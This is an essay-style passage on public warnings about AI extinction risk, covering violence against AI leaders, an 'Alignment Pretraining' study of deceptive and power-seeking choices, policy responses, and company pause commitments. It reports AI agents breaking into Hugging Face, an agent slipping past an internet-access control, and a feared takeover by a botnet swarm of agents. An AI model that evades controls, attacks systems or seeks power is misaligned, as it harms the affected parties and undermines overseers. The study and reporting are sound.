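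People have also attacked supporters of AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts that a few days before the attack on Altman, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) places the firebombing in the context of a broader and less extreme hostility to AI. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that such violence goes back to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century after nobody heeded their complaints. He warned against confusing groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology by force.

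Altman blamed more than one kind of speech. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to calm their rhetoric. He also called a recent New Yorker investigation of his honesty "incendiary". If a magazine article about an executive's character can share the blame for a firebomb, so can almost any serious criticism of a powerful person. The suspect wrote about extinction at length, so warnings of it probably did shape this attack. That is a reason for speakers to reject violence explicitly and to avoid presenting a few executives as humanity's murderers, but a poor reason to stay silent about a danger they have good grounds to believe in.

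### Could stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

Language models learn from human writing, and much of what people have written about AI describes machines that deceive or kill their makers. A model trained to continue text plausibly might therefore behave badly when told that it is an AI, because that is how AIs behave in what it has read. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If this effect is real, publishing vivid accounts of treacherous machines makes such machines slightly more likely.

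Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The models got nearly the same text, about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, differing only in what it contained about AI. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth got the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about one percent of the total, in which AIs faced important decisions. The AIs chose badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

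They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, which an AI system had written from articles, interviews and textbooks about AI safety. Each scenario offered two actions, one of which was deceptive, power-seeking or otherwise against the wishes of the model's developers. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the scenarios from articles but not those in the scenarios from textbooks, so the textbook scenarios test whether the effect spreads to new situations. The table gives the percentage of bad choices.

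| What the training text contained about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

Removing what people write about AI clearly made the model choose better, which supports the worry about ordinary writing. But the removed text included far more than warnings, such as news, product reviews, technical papers and science fiction, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from removing the writing of people like Yudkowsky.

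The extra documents about bad behaviour had a weaker effect. They raised the share of bad choices by six points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others. A model that picked at random would choose badly half the time, so even 51 percent does not show a preference for the bad action.

Commercial models also go through further training that teaches them to be helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, the one trained on extra stories about bad behaviour made better choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. The result depended on timing, however. In versions where the bad examples came only late in the initial training, some of the harm remained.

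The good examples still had an effect after the further training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read them chose badly 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model that had read ordinary text. Many of these documents showed an AI considering the bad action and then rejecting it. The best results therefore came from describing the danger together with a better response, rather than from keeping the model ignorant of it. Developers could get most of the benefit by adding such documents only in the last one percent of the initial training, though the model would score a few points lower on general tests of ability.

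The models were small and answered questions with two options. They could not carry out a long deception, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what an agent does with access to real computers. Each recipe was also so expensive that Tice and colleagues ran it only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the experiment gives reason to take the worry about stories of hostile AI seriously. It also suggests that companies could address the problem by changing their models' training data, without novelists or whistleblowers having to change what they write.

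### What the warnings may have achieved

The warnings' harms should be weighed against their possible benefits for safety, most of which date from the autumn of 2026. The biggest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

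The accord came three weeks after Coxon resigned. In the middle of the month Trump was still saying AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, so something changed his mind, or at least gave him a reason to sign. Public alarm is the obvious explanation, but Amodei had also called for a slower pace in the meantime, and OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. A sceptic might add that a promise the companies can break may benefit them more than the public if it removes the pressure for a law. On the day he signed, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

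Some of the government action that people might credit to Coxon began before he posted anything. Members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the AI companies became public at the end of September, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that it had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack. California's SB 53 was already a year old.

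Other measures came after his resignation, some visibly connected to it. Big Technology observed that politicians were seizing on the researchers' warnings to demand hearings and pauses. The clearest example is Bernie Sanders's promise of a bill to pause AI development. On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI, where people from the AI companies and others who had recently left them testified. Such a hearing would have been hard to hold without insiders willing to speak. None of this has yet produced a binding federal law, so the result so far is mostly public attention.

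Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the same week that Coxon resigned, but its subject was the Hugging Face breach. California's case against OpenAI is an even clearer response to an incident. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* objects that talk of the attack has "evoked science fiction fantasies" of rogue machines, rather than borrowing the language of the warnings. It argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

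AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the allegations. Sostav's Russian report *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* says that a few days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX and asked for a halt to further development. Their demand is much closer to what Coxon and Yudkowsky want, though the nonprofits too argue that the companies cannot adequately control the systems they are building now.

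### When incidents and warnings come together

Even for measures that came after Coxon's posts, it is hard to tell whether the warnings or the incidents caused them. The attack on Hugging Face gave legislators a reason to act, but it also gave researchers a reason to speak and the public a reason to believe them. If the attack would have led to hearings without the warnings, the warnings may look effective only because they came at the same time.

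We can't settle this from the dates, because legislation is slow. California opened its investigation in September, the month Coxon resigned and two months after the attack. Public alarm may have moved Bonta to act. But OpenAI had published its technical report on the attack only in late August, and lawyers who had just received a detailed account of what went wrong would naturally have begun in September too.

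Each cause may also have depended on the other. The attack probably helped Coxon's familiar warning reach its huge audience. Without years of talk about machines that escape human control, reporters might have treated the attack as an ordinary failure of computer security, which is largely how California's lawyers treat it. If both causes were necessary, it makes no sense to ask how much of the accord each one caused.

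Comparing 2023 with 2026 helps a little. In 2023, governments responded to prominent warnings with a summit and an executive order that also covered many other risks, though no incident comparable to the one in 2026 had occurred. In the summer of 2026, an incident came before the great wave of warnings, and members of Congress responded with a bill. So either warnings or an incident can get a response without the other. But the comparison is rough, because ChatGPT had just appeared in 2023 and the models of 2026 were far more capable.

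Legislators' own papers would be better evidence. A draft dated August would show that a bill's sponsor had started work before Coxon's posts, and a memo citing the calls her office received after them would show that he had influenced her. The same standard applies to claims of harm. A critic who blames the warnings for the AI race has to separate their effect from ChatGPT's.

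## Can someone build AI and warn against it at the same time?

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both said in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone. Coxon had just left Anthropic because of that fear, while Hubinger kept his job there. Hubinger's choice puzzles many people, including campaigners who share his fear. Some critics think it shows that people at AI companies don't mean what they say.

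### The case for staying

The usual defence begins with the claim that someone will build powerful AI anyway. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and their Chinese competitors would carry on. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The claim that others will build it is convincing for one engineer, whom a company can replace, and fairly convincing for one company. It is much less convincing for all the leading companies together, since few others have the staff and chips to take over. People who believed the claim also helped make it true, as when fear of Google contributed to the founding of OpenAI.

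The defence also holds only if careful builders make a difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the odds of AI going well depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He objects to people who treat those odds as fixed. He also thinks Anthropic improves other companies through what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

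There is some evidence for this beyond Amodei's word. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits voluntary safety frameworks like Anthropic's with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Amodei admits that a company influences others most when it is ahead of them, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

An example with invented numbers shows why that admission matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company is first to build advanced AI, and 10 percent if a careful one is. If a careful company joins the race and has a one in four chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20 to 17.5 percent. But if its entry makes the others hurry, so that the risk from a careless winner rises to 24 percent, the overall risk is 20.5 percent, higher than if it had stayed out. Its entry lowers the overall risk only if it adds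 less than about 3.3 percentage points to the risk from a careless winner. A successful race to the top would reduce that risk instead, but nobody has measured either effect.

The last part of the defence is that insiders know more than outsiders and get more attention. Coxon's posts would hardly have spread as they did if he had been a school mathematics teacher. But he drew his audience by leaving, as Hinton and Kokotajlo had done before him. So this is a better argument for having worked at an AI company than for staying at one. However, the knowledge of people who leave goes out of date, and they can no longer influence how the company trains its next model.

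### An excuse for every competitor

Anyone in a race can say that someone worse would otherwise win, but the competitors can't all be the most careful. Altman used this reasoning about Google, Anthropic's staff use it about OpenAI, and American politicians use it about China. A Chinese engineer could use it about all of them.

In *Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. George hates chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and he learns that if he refuses, a more zealous man will take it and push the research further. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do, since George would have to give his working life to something he thinks is wrong.

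George's reason for accepting might still be correct. If the other chemist really would make deadlier weapons, people are safer with George in the job. But an outsider who hears George explain this learns very little, since a chemist who wanted only the salary would give the same explanation. George could do more to convince her by saying in advance what he would refuse to do, and then refusing when his employer asked him to do it.

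The companies are in a similar position with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do. All would be safer if every company slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground and hardly reduces the danger. A company that understands this can sincerely ask for a law that binds everyone and keep racing until the law exists.

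### Would someone who believed the warning stop?

A fisherman may believe that the fleet is emptying the sea, keep fishing because one boat makes little difference, and campaign for a quota. We would start to doubt him if he opposed the quota when it came, or used the delay to buy a much bigger boat. Anthropic is a large participant in AI development. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, the most in history. The argument that one participant makes little difference therefore works better for Hubinger than for Amodei, whose decisions affect how fast his rivals move.

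Amodei doesn't rely on that reply alone. He also believes that developers can make the risks very small, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, he called the arguments that AI cannot be built safely "nonsense". Given these beliefs, he is consistent when he warns about careless building and tries to build carefully.

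The blogger Zvi, who takes the danger of extinction seriously, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely without explaining why he thinks so, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong in time to stop. Zvi also thinks that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic gets others to race too, which is not worth it if even Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate, as he believes.

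Zvi would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. If his only objection is that a pause is infeasible, he should work to make one possible. If he would oppose a pause even with everyone taking part, he accepts some risk to humanity for the sake of AI's benefits, and the public would probably like to know how much risk.

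Campaigners who want a halt object that the companies never asked permission to take that risk. Guido Reichstadter, who spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, told Futurism that no company has a right to consciously endanger his life and his family's. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* describes a later protest in March 2026, where nearly 200 people demanded that Amodei publicly commit to a pause. One organiser, Michaël Trazzi, pointed out that the heads of the laboratories themselves say the risk is real. Reichstadter's objection holds even if Amodei's calculation is right, because it concerns consent, which a surgeon needs even for an operation that would improve the patient's chances.

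The campaigners' demands have since grown. *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) reports that in September they asked employees of both companies to leave their jobs and called for a global treaty to limit what advanced AI can do. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that they gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November while its shares began trading.

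People also accuse the campaigners of inconsistency. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, observes that for a movement about the apocalypse, AI safety advocates are not very open to drastic measures. But people who are sure of a danger still disagree about what will reduce it, and most of them have jobs, children and moral limits. So if a protester doesn't block an AI company's doors, or an engineer doesn't quit, that is only weak evidence that their fear of extinction is insincere.

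Critics of the industry mostly doubt that the companies want to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who did not think this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Events since then partly support his view.

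### Promises and pauses

Anthropic once made a promise that could have distinguished it from George. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safeguards for increasingly capable models and committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this policy with a version without the pledge. The new version has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them.

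Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave TIME a blunter reason, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic already had plenty of competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. Dropping it weakens Amodei's assurance that the company would stop if it had to. To its credit, Anthropic openly withdrew the promise when it could have kept the wording and reinterpreted it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

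On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, AI company employees published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) makes clear that the signatories wanted a way to slow development in case the world needed it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

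These employees risked little by signing, since they did so alongside 1,300 colleagues and OpenAI endorsed the idea. Still, their request was sensible for people in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies cannot agree to slow down unless each can check that the others have done so, and building the means to check would take time. Zvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without this groundwork, it will later be too late to coordinate, or governments will have to use much worse methods.

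Amodei's September essay went further and said that companies had to slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the making of better AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

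- outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress;
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The other steps quickly met opposition. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

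Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He argued that they can learn a great deal from today's models. This is a reasonable argument about research, but it is hard for his critics to test, because it makes a pause premature in 2023 and his other arguments make one infeasible in 2026.

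Some AI developers have slowed down. OpenAI paused work several times in 2026, each time after something had gone wrong or looked likely to. Altman told interviewers that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August and a large training run that stayed on hold until August 28. In September, after an agent slipped past a control on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

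These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while without collapsing, although executives had often suggested that no company could slow down alone. They are weaker evidence that the companies' leaders fear extinction. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm has to worry about lawyers, customers and senators, and it would probably have paused even if its leaders dismissed the risk of extinction.

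Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. By Amodei's account, no incident prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, and that more than a hundred others were to follow. Smaller research projects continued. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

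Six weeks is less substantial by Amodei's own earlier standard. In September he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

The sharpest criticism comes from a software industry blogger, in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The post points out that no outsider saw the original November date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in October as a risk, and presented it as leadership once the shares were trading. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay. Most of this is fair, but the blogger acknowledges that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is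 probably real.

Investors did not seem to mind it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning of the November essay. But the company was joining a major share index that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to Amodei.

The table lists the main commitments and what had become of them by early December 2026.

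| Commitment | Made | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will pause if it lacks the required safeguards | September 2023 | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| Anthropic will support a pause if laboratories in several countries stop too | June 2026 | No such agreement exists |
| Anthropic and OpenAI will give evaluators access like an employee's | September 2026 | Evaluators have started, but Zvi says they lack the full access |
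| Anthropic will delay pretraining its next model | Autumn 2026 | Anthropic plans to start in January, or later if its safeguards are not ready |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next | November 2026 | Anthropic calls it an experiment |

The evaluators are the most valuable item in the table because they could check the others. Tech Trenches reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October and published its findings, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Such redactions leave the public having to trust the companies on the very points evaluators were supposed to check, even though Zvi is probably right that the companies mean well and have trade secrets to protect.

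Private lobbying may be more revealing. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October that Anthropic was promoting a draft bill that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reports. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further. If the blog's account is right, Anthropic asked legislators for less than Amodei asked for in public, though within days of the report one of its policy staff had said the company would revise that part of the draft.

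This conduct is what one might expect from people who fear AI and also want to win. They accept delays of weeks but avoid steps that might lose them the race. Their conduct is hard to reconcile with the theory that the fear is an act, since someone pretending would not need to delay training, and equally hard to reconcile with the company's old claim that it would stop when its safeguards fell behind.

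### What audiences make of mixed roles

Climate researchers have faced a similar difficulty. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans a short message from an invented climate scientist, written in six versions. Some only reported a finding or described the risks, one called for action in general terms, and two recommended a policy, either limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants or more nuclear power plants. People found the scientist about equally credible in every version except the one that recommended nuclear power. Advocacy alone therefore did little to hurt his credibility, and the one drop may reflect dislike of nuclear power.

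This is encouraging for Bengio and Hinton, who resemble that scientist. Amodei also sells AI, so he is more like a scientist who warned about carbon dioxide while running a coal company.

Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) came closer to this in *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice*. In two online surveys, they asked Americans to imagine a climate researcher who advised people to use less energy, and told them how much energy the researcher used. Participants found researchers who used a lot of energy less credible and were less inclined to follow their advice. In a 2019 follow-up, the same team found that researchers regained much of the lost credibility if they had since reduced their energy use.

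Respondents in those surveys had some reason to react as they did. Someone who flies constantly while telling others not to may not think flying matters much, but his flights aren't evidence about whether the climate is in danger. If the result carries over to AI, Anthropic's delay should make its warnings more believable, provided the public believes the delay was real. All these studies measured what people said right after reading about an invented person, and none involved a company.

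Protesters who want a halt to AI development may also affect how people see Amodei. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. When the radical group used extreme tactics such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more, apparently because it looked less radical by contrast. Extreme demands without extreme tactics did not increase support for the moderate group.

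Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The survey had no control group of people who hadn't heard the news, so something else that week might have caused the change. Simpson worked on both studies, so they are less independent than they look.

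By this reasoning, a human barricade outside Anthropic might help moderate campaigners for AI safety, but merely demanding a worldwide ban would not. The barricade might even help Amodei, whose calls for a 60-day wait sound mild by comparison. But Amodei's company builds the technology being protested against, whereas Friends of the Earth does not drill for oil. Nobody has tested whether radicals improve the image of a moderate in his position, and people could just as easily see him as the target.

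### The atomic scientists

Like Anthropic, the physicists who built the atomic bomb began by arguing that someone worse, in their case Hitler, would otherwise have the technology first. Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb. Almost all his colleagues stayed, although the original reason for the work was gone. Their example suggests that a promise to stop when circumstances change is hard to keep, because by then the work has its own momentum.

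After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb began to warn the public. Late in 1945 they formed a federation to lobby in Washington, and a group in Chicago founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They opposed a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic research, and in 1946 Congress put the research under a civilian commission instead. They succeeded partly because legislators did not understand the bomb and listened to the people who did.

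The scientists failed in their larger aim of placing dangerous atomic work under an international authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, helped write a plan for this, and the United States took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union would not accept it, and the scientists' knowledge of physics gave them no influence over Stalin.

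Oppenheimer went on advising the government. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, the committee he chaired advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. It also favoured making more of the smaller atomic weapons, so its members were trying to limit the arms race while contributing to it. President Truman overruled them on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges against him.

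The physicist Hans Bethe had also spoken against the hydrogen bomb. After war broke out in Korea he agreed to work on it, partly because he hoped to prove it was impossible. It turned out to be possible, and he helped build it. He later used his standing as an adviser to argue for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Bethe was plainly sincere, and his career includes both the best and the worst results of working on a technology one has warned against.

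Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the Bulletin's founders, admitted in 1951 that scientists' warnings, meant to frighten people into being reasonable, had frightened many into blind hatred. People afraid of the bomb could conclude that their own country needed more bombs.

The atomic scientists could warn the public more easily than Amodei can. They owned no shares in the bomb, so the public had less reason to suspect them of selling it, and everyone had seen it work. But Amodei controls the pace of his own laboratory, which Oppenheimer never did after the war, and he can slow it without asking a president.

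### What makes a warning useful

Someone who builds AI can make a warning worth hearing by describing how the harm would happen. Amodei did this in September when he described the swarm of agents and the botnet. A security engineer can examine each step and say which one would fail, which isn't possible with the bare statement that AI could kill everyone. Amodei also gave a period of 6 to 12 months, so by September 2027 people can judge whether he was roughly right about what such agents can do.

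A useful warning also states how uncertain the speaker is and what would change his mind. A percentage conveys only the uncertainty. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This would be much more credible if he named a test result that would convince him.

Listeners need to know what the speaker stands to gain or lose. Mary Phuong handled this well when she warned viewers about her salary. A chief executive could mention his shares, any upcoming sale of them, and which of his proposals would hurt his competitors more than his own company. Jensen Huang could do the same when he reassures people.

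Finally, the speaker should ask for something that the listener can do and that has some chance of working, since fear moves few people who don't believe they can do anything effective about it. The protesters' request that staff resign gives several thousand engineers a decision to make but gives everyone else nothing to do. Voters can ask candidates about a legal waiting period. Without waiting for Congress, Anthropic could also let an outside evaluator publish a log of how its staff used each new model during the 14 days.
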